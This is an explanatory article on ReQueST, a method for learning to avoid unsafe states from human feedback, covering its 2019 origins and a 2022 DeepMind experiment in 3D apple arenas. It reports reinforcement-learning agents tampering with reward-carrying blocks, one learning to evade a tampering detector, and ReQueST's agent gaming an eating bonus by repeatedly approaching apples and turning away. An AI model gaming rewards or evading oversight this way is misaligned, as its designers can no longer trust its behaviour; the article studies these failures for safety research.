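# ReQueST in 3D environments: learning to avoid unsafe states from human feedback

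## The problem of learning about danger, and the ReQueST method

ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, is a method for teaching an agent which situations to avoid before it encounters any of them. A neural network generates clips of hypothetical behaviour, a person judges them, and the agent learns from those judgements. Five researchers introduced the method in 2019 and tested it on two simple two-dimensional tasks. In January 2022, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues reported in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that it also works in first-person 3D scenes, with all feedback coming from real people.

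*ReQueST in 3D environments: learning to avoid unsafe states from human feedback* is a short post from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). It accompanies a longer 2022 paper, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, by the same six people: Matthew Rahtz, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar, Zachary Kenton and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Jan Leike of OpenAI. In the paper, they describe an agent that collects apples in a small arena and learns from data that human contractors supplied. They claim an order-of-magnitude reduction in unsafe behaviour compared with standard reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the method they use dates from 2019, and the problem it addresses is older.

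### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. It can't know what an action leads to until it has tried that action or a similar one. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which, if trained this way, would learn to avoid cliffs only by driving off one. This does no harm in a simulator, but many real tasks don't have a good simulator.

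An unsafe state is a situation the agent should never enter, such as the drop beyond the cliff edge. Safe exploration is the problem of learning a task without entering unsafe states. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described it as arguably the most studied problem on its list. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call it a fundamental challenge that limits the use of such agents in the real world.

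Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define the problem as keeping every intermediate version of the agent safe, as well as the final one. They add that this is almost impossible without prior knowledge of the environment, because the agent could then learn which moves are dangerous only by trial and error. Every method therefore has to assume something, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts earlier work by these assumptions. Some methods, for instance, give the agent the exact safety constraint in advance, and others give it a fallback action that is always safe. Rahtz and colleagues assume instead that a human can recognise when a trajectory (a sequence of observations and actions) contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

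### Human intervention, and what it costs

The most direct way to use a person who can recognise danger is to have them block the agent's dangerous actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A human watched every frame and, whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the human's decisions, and it oversaw the agent for the rest of training.

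In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The agent learned both games without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the scheme cut deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed outright on this game. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the level for extra points, and after 16 million frames the agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data.

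A patched Blocker fixed most of that. The labour was harder to fix. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations that go by for each such attempt. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives a little over four hours. But $\rho$ was that low only because an untrained agent blunders towards danger constantly. Once the agent had learned to keep away, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. This is an awkward property for a safety method to have: the more careful the agent already is, the longer somebody must watch it. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari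 game with many rooms and ledges, might need 100 million frames before an agent has reached every ledge it could fall from, and the researchers put the cost of watching those at a year or more.

One agent was tested with a penalty alone. It received a large negative reward for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked it, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the network forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone as training went on, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

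Software has since taken over much of the intervening. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a robot arm on five manipulation tasks with a second learning system that decides when to take control from the one operating the arm. The human intervention rate was 0.77%, against 54.03% for HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator supplies the corrections. A human still had to stand by as the safety backstop, even though interventions were rare. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, judge that continuous oversight during training would typically be an infeasible burden.

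Saunders and colleagues list remedies at the end of their paper, including one they did not test. An agent that has built a good model of the world by exploring only its safe regions might work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. They point out that chemists avoid some chemicals that no human has ever come into contact with.

### How the algorithm works

ReQueST is one way to carry out that suggestion. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a hard version of the problem, in which the agent does not know how the environment behaves, what the reward is, or where the unsafe states are. A user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but the user's time is scarce.

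Before asking the user for feedback, ReQueST needs a simulator, which consists of two models. One generates plausible starting states, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Both learn from recorded behaviour, which may be random or may come from an expert who avoids unsafe states. The recordings don't need to include rewards. Feeding the dynamics model its own predictions produces an imagined trajectory.

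The reward model then learns in a loop:

1. The algorithm synthesises a query, meaning an imagined trajectory that it expects to be useful to ask about.
2. The user labels each step of the query.
3. The algorithm retrains the reward model on all the labels so far.
4. It synthesises new queries against the retrained model, and the loop continues until the user is satisfied with the model's predictions.

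The agent acts in the real environment only after this. Earlier methods of learning from human feedback showed the user what the agent had done, so the agent had to visit an unsafe state before the user could object to it.

In the 2019 experiments a label is one of three classes: good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model is a group of neural networks (an ensemble) that together give a probability for each class, and the predicted reward is the average of three fixed class rewards, weighted by those probabilities:

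$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c \,\in\, \{\text{good},\, \text{unsafe},\, \text{neutral}\}} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state after it, and $R_c$ the reward for class $c$. In the navigation task Reddy and colleagues set these rewards to 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Suppose the model gives a step a probability of 0.6 of being good, 0.1 of being unsafe and 0.3 of being neutral. The predicted reward is

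$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) + 0.3 \times 0 = -0.4$$

So a step that is probably good can still score lower than one that is certain to achieve nothing. With these numbers, a step's predicted reward is positive only if the step is more than ten times as likely to be good as unsafe. The agent's caution therefore depends on a constant the designers picked as well as on the user's feedback.

For deployment the method uses model predictive control, a technique that has long run chemical plants and oil refineries. The controller uses the dynamics model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead, and looks for the sequence with the highest total predicted reward over the next $H$ steps:

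$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} \hat{r}(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})$$

The agent carries out only the start of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Frequent replanning keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, DeepMind's post on the original work, Leike and Reddy (2019) explain that they chose a planner over an ordinary trial-and-error learner because a planner can predict the consequences of an action without first experiencing them. Safety therefore depends on both the reward model and the dynamics model. A reward model that recognises the bottom of a cliff perfectly is no help if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the car will stop in time.

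### Choosing what to ask

If the queries were random clips, the user would spend most of their time labelling uneventful ones. Calculating which label would most improve the final agent is intractable, so Reddy and colleagues choose queries using four scores that are easier to compute, called acquisition functions. Each one produces a different kind of query.

The first is high where the networks in the ensemble predict different rewards, so a label there provides information missing from the existing data. Reddy and colleagues show an example of such a query on their project page, in which the car in Car Racing, a simple driving game, drives to the edge of the road and slows down.

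A second acquisition function looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. The planner will aim for this behaviour after deployment, so a mistake here does more damage than a mistake anywhere else. If the model wrongly gives a high score to something useless, the agent will do it on purpose, which is reward hacking. A high-reward query shows the user the behaviour while it is still imaginary. When the model is accurate, the query shows something unremarkable, such as the car driving down the road and making a turn.

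Another function minimises predicted reward to produce likely disasters. In the driving game, this makes the car leave the road as fast as it can. These examples are needed because recordings of careful behaviour contain few disasters or none, and a classifier cannot learn a class without examples. The remaining function favours novelty, regardless of predicted reward. It finds errors that the first function, which looks for disagreement within the ensemble, can miss, because the ensemble's members can all agree and still be wrong about a region where they have no data.

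To build a query, the algorithm adjusts an imagined trajectory $\tau$ by gradient steps so as to maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four acquisition functions and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the simulator: the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the one before and the action. The number $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. At zero the optimiser is free to put together a sequence that could never happen, as long as it scores well on $J$. At a very high value it produces ordinary behaviour that teaches the reward model little.

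The setting changes the queries visibly. With $\lambda$ tuned for realism, Reddy and colleagues found that the novelty query in Car Racing shows the car standing still. With $\lambda$ tuned for information, the car heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map. The other three kinds keep their general character but look less realistic and push their scores harder. Neither end is right in general, and the best value differed between the two tasks in the 2019 paper. (Running an optimisation for every query is also slow, a cost that later researchers set out to remove.)

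### The 2019 tests

In all of these experiments, a program with access to the true rewards labelled the queries in place of a human user, so the labels were free of noise and the effects of fatigue.

The navigation task is set on a flat square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent starts at the lower left. For the test, Leike and Reddy deliberately moved the start to the upper right, next to the trap. The baselines, which they adapted from earlier work, gather their clips by running an agent in the training environment, either at random or in pursuit of predicted reward. Such an agent finds the goal almost at once and then stops exploring, so the user never gets to label the trap. ReQueST can start an imagined trajectory anywhere, including next to the trap.

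Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states and that its agent never entered the trap in the test, while the baselines failed 75% of the time. In the charts in Leike and Reddy's post, ReQueST's crash rate falls from around 0.9 to nearly zero as the queries accumulate, but the rate at which the agent reached the goal stays between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Since unsafe steps were scored −10 and good ones 1, one would expect the agent to err by missing the goal rather than by entering an unsafe state.

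The same task gave a clear example of reward hacking. Models trained on the baselines' clips misjudged the boundary of the goal and predicted high reward outside it. A planner that uses such a model will steer the agent to one of those places, where the high reward exists only in the model's predictions. ReQueST's high-reward queries are also chosen for high predicted reward, so they show these places to the simulated user. The user labels them as not good, and the next round of training lowers their predicted reward before any agent has acted on the error.

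In Car Racing, the harder test, the agent sees images and must drive over as many new patches of road as possible while staying off the grass. The dynamics model has to learn from data how the image changes as the car moves. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700 at its best, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues also ran an ablation, training reward models with some of the four acquisition functions left out. They found no fixed ranking, because how much each function helped depended on the task and on how many labels the model already had.

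That finding and the sensitivity to $\lambda$ make the method harder to use than the headline results suggest, because someone has to choose the mix of queries and the value of $\lambda$ for each new task. In a video game, one can deploy an agent with each of several settings and keep the best. Where a crash matters, those trial deployments would risk the accidents that the method is meant to prevent.

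Reddy and colleagues got the perfect score in navigation using hand-coded dynamics instead of learned ones, with $\lambda$ set to zero and queries one step long. In effect, the simulated user labelled single points on a map. The result is good evidence that well-chosen labels can teach a reward model about a trap that no agent has visited. It provides little evidence about whether a learned simulator is accurate enough to generate the trap. The only result that tests this is from Car Racing, where the danger is a strip of grass.

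When the training and test conditions matched, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. Its advantage is that its reward model is more robust, remaining reliable when the agent meets states that ordinary training would not have taken it to. This is arguably the case that matters for safety, but it is a narrower advantage than learning faster or performing better in all conditions.

The most serious gap concerns the simulator's training data. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the dynamics model in the 2019 work learned from random exploration, which was itself potentially unsafe. A car that steers at random ends up on the grass, and if the grass had been a cliff, the accident would have happened before a user saw the first query. The 2019 paper allows for safe expert demonstrations as an alternative, but its experiments do not show that an agent can learn about a danger that the demonstrations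 avoid.

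## The 3D experiment with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues made three changes to the experiments in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. People supplied both the feedback and the recordings for the dynamics model. The tasks took place in first-person 3D scenes, where the agent sees only what is in front of it, instead of in two dimensions. People gave feedback through reward sketches instead of the three labels. A reward sketch is a curve that a person draws over a video to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. It was unclear beforehand whether a neural network could learn to simulate such scenes well enough from images, or whether people could provide enough good data.

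### The apple task

The agent moves around a small arena built in the Unity game engine and tries to eat three apples, which it does by getting close enough to them. Two apples are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. An episode lasts 900 steps, and wall colours, floor colours and apple positions vary between episodes.

In the cliff edge variant, the floor ends in a drop, and falling off is a safety violation. In the dangerous blocks variant, touching either of two red blocks is a violation. Each variant comes in three sizes, making six environments. Smaller arenas are harder because the hazards are closer. The two open apples always appear near the gate, so in a large arena the edge is far from anything the agent needs, and the blocks also start further out.

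In the blocks arenas, the researchers started the agent only in places where it could see the blocks in its first frame, because otherwise the dynamics model generated blocks in arbitrary positions.

### How the blocks carry the reward

The environment also communicates reward through the blocks. The idea comes from REALab, a platform for studying tampering that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built at DeepMind. An agent tampers when it interferes with whatever communicates its objective and then pursues the corrupted objective. This cannot happen in an ordinary reinforcement learning simulator, because no action can alter the reward signal. In REALab, the positions of physical objects encode the reward, and the agent can push those objects.

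The apple arena has a base block and an offset block. When they are about one metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of $r$, the environment moves the offset block $r$ metres further away. Suppose the base block started at position $b_0$ and is now at $b$. The environment places the offset block at $b_0 + 1 + r$, and the agent receives the distance between the blocks minus one metre:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (b_0 + 1 + r) - b - 1 = r + (b_0 - b)$$

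The environment positions the offset block relative to the base block's starting position, but measures the distance from the base block's current position. If the agent pushes the offset block, the environment puts it back on the next step, so the reward is corrupted only briefly. If the agent pushes the base block two metres away from the offset block, every later reward is 2 too high until the blocks reset at the end of the episode. By this formula, the agent gains 4 extra reward in two steps, more than the 3 it earns for eating all three apples.

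### Training the simulator

Twenty contractors recorded 15,000 exploratory trajectories, which took about 160 person-hours. Each trajectory lasted 16 seconds, for a total of about 67 hours of play. Contractors were told that their main objective was to explore, and that eating apples was only part of this. They were asked to visit every part of the arena, look at things from many angles and distances, sometimes spend most of a recording turning around, and be as careful as possible about the edge or the blocks. The interface randomly varied how strongly each key press moved the agent, so that the dynamics model's training data would cover the full range of possible actions.

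The work was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line. Rahtz and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each contractor's actions changed and watching many recordings at once at high speed.

The dynamics model has 50 million parameters and consists of three networks. An encoder condenses all the frames so far in the episode into a list of numbers called a latent state. It uses all the frames because a single frame does not show what is behind the agent. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns any latent state back into an image of 96 by 72 pixels.

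During training, the model starts from six random points in a recorded trajectory and predicts 150 steps ahead from each. The loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels, measured at ten randomly chosen steps in each prediction. Training on long predictions helps keep the predicted scene coherent, which matters because the agent later plans 100 steps ahead. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the six environments. Training took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

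### Collecting the reward sketches

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced reward sketching in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, as a way for people to specify new tasks for a robot. In the apple task, a contractor moves the mouse across a drawing area to play an imagined clip backwards and forwards, and draws a curve underneath it. The instructions fixed the heights:

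| What the frame shows | Height of the sketch |
|---|---|
| No apple in view, or too blurry to tell | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block | −10 |

Contractors were not allowed to draw heights between 0 and −10. When the agent was near both an apple and a hazard, they were to draw −10. Because getting too close to a hazard already counts as −10, the reward model can learn to keep the agent back from the edge even if no clip shows a fall.

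Contractors first sketched 500 clips in which the imagined agent acted at random. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on these sketches, then collected 200 more on clips optimised for high or low predicted reward. These two objectives are among the four acquisition functions from 2019. The optimiser adjusts only the actions. Each clip starts from a real observation in a contractor's recording, and the dynamics model generates everything after it. This version has no realism term, so there is no weight $\lambda$ to tune, but unlike the 2019 version, it cannot start a query in a place that no recording covers.

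The reward model is a small convolutional network that takes one frame and predicts the height of the sketch, rescaled from −1 to 1. Few random clips show an apple at close range, so the researchers drew 40% of each training batch from frames near an apple, 30% from frames near a hazard and 30% from the rest. To find bad sketches, they trained the model, ranked the sketches by how poorly it fitted them, corrected the worst and retrained it, repeating this until they found no more problems.

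The sketches reportedly took 10 person-hours in total, but at the stated 90 seconds each, 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours. Either figure is small compared with the 160 hours spent recording trajectories, so most of the human labour went into teaching the simulator how the arena looks and moves rather than teaching the agent what people want.

### Planning in the real arena

After training, the agent acts by model predictive control. It generates 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, made up of a random number of turns in one direction followed by walking straight ahead. The dynamics model predicts the frames that each sequence $A$ would produce, and the reward model scores them:

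$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\, \hat{r}(\hat{o}_{t+k})$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+k}$ is the frame predicted for $k$ steps ahead and $\hat{r}$ is its predicted reward, to which the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating apples. The factor 0.99 discounts later rewards, so the last frame counts about 37% as much as the first. The agent carries out the first 50 steps of the best sequence and then plans again.

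A 900-step episode therefore needs 18 plans, and

$$18 \times 128 \times 100 = 230{,}400$$

predicted frames. With the work spread over 50 machines, an episode took about 15 minutes, whereas a contractor played one in 16 seconds. That is roughly 50 seconds of computation for each plan, and each plan covers less than one second of movement. A Unity scene can wait for the agent to finish planning, but a moving car could not.

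### Results at the cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST on 1,500 episodes in each environment, using three reward models trained from different random seeds. They compared it with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent that learns without a dynamics model. The environment gave R2D2 a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. They also compared ReQueST with an agent that took random actions, which they tuned to eat as many apples as random movement allows.

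ReQueST's agent ate about two of the three apples on average. The model-free baseline ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge over 900 times before it learned not to. The random agent ate about one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

In total, ReQueST committed 3 to 20 times fewer violations than the model-free baseline. The "order of magnitude" in the paper's abstract fairly describes the middle of that range but overstates the lower end. If the baseline fell at least 900 times in every cliff edge arena and the best ratio was 20, ReQueST still fell at least 45 times in each.

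All the violations during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while recording trajectories for the dynamics model. The agent learned entirely inside the simulator and made very few errors once deployed. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent the contractors' falls, and they expect that incentives to be careful would bring the number of violations very close to zero. This is plausible, since people can recognize that a cliff is dangerous without falling off it, but they did not run the experiment with more careful contractors. They also suggest recording people doing tasks they already perform, so that collecting the data would cause no additional accidents.

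The ratio also depends on the baseline, R2D2. The researchers tuned R2D2 to learn the task in as few steps as possible, and it had no mechanism for limiting accidents during training. The comparison therefore shows how much safer ReQueST is than ordinary reinforcement learning, but not how it would compare with another method designed for safe exploration.

### Results with the dangerous blocks

The baseline barely performed the task in the blocks arenas. It learned to move the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value until the end of the episode, and from then on it could not detect the reward from eating an apple. ReQueST's agent was the only one of those compared that collected apples competently. It committed more violations than at the cliff edge because the blocks stand between the agent and the apples in the smaller arenas.

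The baseline's failure was unsurprising. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had already trained R2D2 on a very similar apple task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The same kind of agent earned 14.8 when it received its reward through a channel it could not tamper with.

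ReQueST had two advantages. Its reward came from the reward model, so it gained nothing by pushing the blocks apart, and the contractors had marked closeness to the blocks as −10. The baseline had only the reward that the blocks conveyed, with no penalty for touching them. Adding a penalty might not have made the comparison much fairer, because Uesato and colleagues tried something similar with little success. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty when it did, and ended the episode if the network was more than 50% confident. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

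Uesato and colleagues' own solution, decoupled approval, worked much better. The agent asks for feedback on one action but takes another, chosen independently, so an action that corrupts the feedback does not get credit for it. The best version tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with the secure reward, and earned 13.7. ReQueST is therefore not the only known way to do a task of this kind, although the approval in those experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. They also warn that methods that discourage tampering through feedback alone, among which they list ReQueST, may fail if the agent finds a form of tampering that the evaluator does not notice, whereas tampering that involves a red block in plain view is about the easiest form to notice.

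### Safe recordings and sparse labels

The dynamics model may have learned what a fall looks like from the contractors' accidents, in which case more careful contractors might produce a worse agent. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by retraining ReQueST on only the safe trajectories. The agent's safety at test time did not change significantly in either the cliff edge or the blocks arenas.

The agent learned to avoid a danger that nobody in its training data had run into, which the 2019 experiments had not shown. This result is also the best support for the projection of near-zero violations, because it means the accidents were a by-product of careless recording and contributed little to what the agent learned. The safe recordings still showed the edge and the blocks from many distances, so the dynamics model did not have to generate a hazard that was absent from its training data.

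Another comparison replaced the sketches with sparse labels, which mark the important events but not progress towards them. At the cliff edge, the agent trained this way barely managed to eat one apple consistently, and it also struggled with the blocks. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had only about 10 examples of the task being done. A sketch gives information about every frame in which an apple is visible, even when the agent walks past it.

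Rahtz and colleagues suspect that sparse labels also weaken the optimised queries. If reward appears only at the moment of eating, a small change to the actions usually doesn't change the predicted reward, so the optimiser has no signal for how to improve them. They could not test this because the reward models trained on sparse labels were too poor.

### How much data the models need

To see how the dynamics model depends on the amount of data, the researchers generated 100,000 trajectories with random actions and trained models on subsets of different sizes. The prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew, with no threshold below which the simulator suddenly stopped working. The error roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts it by about the same proportion. The improvement was levelling off by 100,000 trajectories, and even the model trained on all of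 them produced some blurry predictions.

The random trajectories took no human time and were made without the contractors' care. The method is supposed to make random movement unnecessary, so one could measure this curve only in a simulator. The curve shows how error changes with the number of trajectories, but not how many careful human recordings equal a given number of random ones.

The reward model needed far less data. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 of the 700 sketches collected, which would take just over six hours to make at 90 seconds each.

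## Why the 3D agents failed, and what the method assumes

In the cliff edge environment, ReQueST's agent made very few safety errors once deployed, but it left about a third of the apples uneaten. Rahtz and colleagues attributed most of its failures to the learned simulator and to their hand-written rule for rewarding the agent for eating.

### Finding the fault

To tell whether the dynamics model or the reward model had caused a failure, the researchers fed the dynamics model the frames from a real episode up to the point of failure. They then used a keyboard to move around the simulated arena while a graph showed the predicted reward. Suppose the agent had stopped just short of an apple. If the simulated apple dissolves as the researcher approaches it, the dynamics model is at fault, but if the apple stays sharp and the predicted reward doesn't rise, the fault is in the reward model.

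The researchers also replayed the imagined sequences that the agent had considered and rejected. In one episode, an apple was in view, but the agent turned and went the other way. The rejected sequences included going to the apple, so the planner had found the right move. That sequence scored too low because the reward model did not respond to the apple.

### Shimmering apples

In the simulator, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and over long predictions the whole scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. The predicted reward fluctuated along with the image. It also sometimes failed to rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or had the wrong magnitude. In rare cases the reward model did not respond to an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of these errors also came from the simulator, although inconsistent sketches could explain some of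 them.

The simulator's faults also affected the human feedback. Contractors had instructions to treat a see-through or half-missing apple as absent, and one that vanished and came back as a new apple. A flickering apple therefore made the reward sketch jump, and the reward model learned from those jumps.

Contractors were told to draw a score of 0 when a frame was too distorted to read. This is a questionable choice for safety, because a frame close to a hazard scores −1. If the reward model learns both rules, a plan whose predicted frames become unreadable will score higher than one that visibly ends at the cliff edge, and the agent will get no penalty for choosing a future that the simulator can't predict.

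Rahtz and colleagues think the dynamics model's design was the main bottleneck, since even the version trained on 100,000 random trajectories had these problems. But the six models trained on contractors' recordings probably also had too little data. They ended with a loss of about 15 on their training data and about 30 on new data, and a gap that large usually means more data would help.

### The bonus for eating apples

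Because the sketches reward closeness to a visible apple, the predicted reward drops from near 1 to 0 at the moment the agent eats one. Under the sketches alone, the best policy is to walk up to an apple and stay there, which over a 100-step plan would score up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1} \approx 63$$

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, described a similar "positive circuits" problem. Human trainers tend to give generally positive reward, so an agent that values future reward highly can collect more by going in circles than by reaching the goal and ending the episode. Knox and Stone got better behaviour by making the agent value future reward less, or by letting the task continue after the goal. Neither change would have helped with the apples, because the reward falls as soon as an apple disappears, whether or not the episode ends.

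Rahtz and colleagues instead added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. They meant this pattern to represent an apple that was close and then suddenly disappeared. A single bonus early in a plan is worth more than the reward for standing beside an apple throughout the plan.

The agent learned to produce the pattern without eating anything. It moved close to an apple, which raised the predicted reward above 0.7, and then turned sharply away, which took the apple out of view and lowered the prediction. It could then look back and repeat the process for another bonus.

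The reward model was correct here, since contractors were supposed to draw 0 whenever no apple was on the screen. The high-reward queries that *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* relies on to catch reward hacking therefore could not have worked. In the apple task, the optimiser generated those queries from the reward model's predictions without the bonus, so it did not search for behaviour that exploits the bonus. Even if a clip had happened to show the trick, a careful contractor would have drawn a peak followed by a drop to 0, which is the pattern that triggers the bonus.

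Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential function, gives each state a fixed value. With $\gamma$ close to 1, whatever the agent gains by approaching an apple it loses by leaving, so going back and forth earns nothing. Any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to change it, from standing to eating, so a potential function alone would not have been enough. But their bonus had no matching cost for turning back towards the apple, which is why the agent could collect it again and again.

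The bonus may also have made the agent less cautious. A plan that stayed close to a hazard for all 100 steps would score about −63, and one early bonus would outweigh that, even though the contractors' instructions ranked avoiding hazards above eating apples. The rule as written would also give the bonus to an agent that moved from an apple to a red block within 15 steps, because −1 is below 0.1. Rahtz and colleagues do not report this happening.

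They needed the bonus partly because their reward model takes a single frame as input. Eating is a change between frames, and a frame from just after the agent eats an apple can look the same as a frame of empty floor. The model therefore can't detect eating, however many examples it learns from. Other versions of ReQueST did not have this limit. For the comparison with sparse labels, the researchers gave the reward model five frames so that it could recognise eating. In the 2019 driving game, the reward model's input included the dynamics model's memory of earlier frames.

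Memory alone would not have been enough, because the sketch still falls to 0 when the apple disappears. Rahtz and colleagues see two options for tasks with several stages. People can draw a separate curve for each stage, as the contractors did, but this requires an extra mechanism to handle the jump between stages. Or they can draw one curve for progress through the whole task, but then they have to remember everything that has happened in the episode. The contractors sketched 50 steps at a time, from episodes of up to 900 steps.

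### Checking an agent before deployment

Developers could in principle run an agent through whole episodes in the learned simulator to check for accidents before letting it act in the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues say their simulator was not good enough for this. It would have to stay coherent and closely match the real arena for an entire episode, but they trained it on 150-step predictions.

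A somewhat better simulator might not be enough either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies simulators that rank two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the wrong order, so that the one that does better in simulation does worse in reality. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, almost any imperfect simulator ranks some pair wrongly. Small misrankings may be harmless, so the paper also derives a condition that rules out large ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no misranking can be larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as

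$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of the next state. ReQueST's planner used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the left side 100. The highest possible total reward is then also 100. To rule out misrankings larger than 10, $\delta$ must be below $10/100^2 = 0.001$, so after any action in any state, the simulator may misplace at most a tenth of one percent of the probability. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states, and it describes the worst case, so a less accurate simulator may still rank most agents correctly. But a simulator in which apples flicker in and out of existence is a long way from having the guarantee.

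*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes such an exploit on a humanoid robot. A controller trained in a learned simulator moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another case, an invisible force pulled the box towards a distant hand. The researchers fixed the simulator by running these controllers on the real robot and retraining on the results. This is reasonable when the only consequence is a missed grasp, but if the simulator were wrong about a cliff, the robot would have to go over it to collect the data for the fix.

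Without reliable full-length tests, Rahtz and colleagues checked each model separately. The usual check on a reward model is its test loss, meaning its error on sketches held back from training, but this predicted the agent's performance poorly. This was partly because the clips came from random or optimised actions and did not represent the situations a deployed agent would reach. The bonus also depended on exact values. Predicting 0.68 instead of 0.72 hardly affects the test loss, but it determines whether the agent receives the bonus of 100.

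*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a better answer above worse ones, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. The paper shows that some errors harm training, while others make no difference or even speed it up. Scores that accounted for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

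Rahtz and colleagues found that exploring the simulator by hand was the best way to judge a reward model, but it was too slow for comparing many models. They also tried making a small set of very careful test sketches, but gave up because each of the six environments needed its own set. They instead chose the reward model's settings by seeing which agents did best in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

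In the DeepMind post, Rahtz and colleagues describe an agent that avoids unsafe behaviour without first having tried it in the real world. This is true of the final agent's training, but choosing its settings meant deploying other agents whose safety nobody had established. The reported violations do not include accidents in those trial runs. (They don't include R2D2's tuning runs either, so this does not bias the comparison in an obvious direction.)

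Slow planning makes this kind of testing take a lot of computing time. Each episode takes 15 minutes on 50 machines, so the 1,500 test episodes in each environment come to 18,750 machine-hours. Planning was slow partly because the bonus isn't differentiable. The researchers couldn't improve a plan with gradient steps, as the 2019 planner had, so they sampled many plans instead. Developers can also use ReQueST to train an ordinary agent inside the simulator. That agent would act much faster, but Rahtz and colleagues preferred planning because it needed no further training.

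### Safe data, near misses and visible danger

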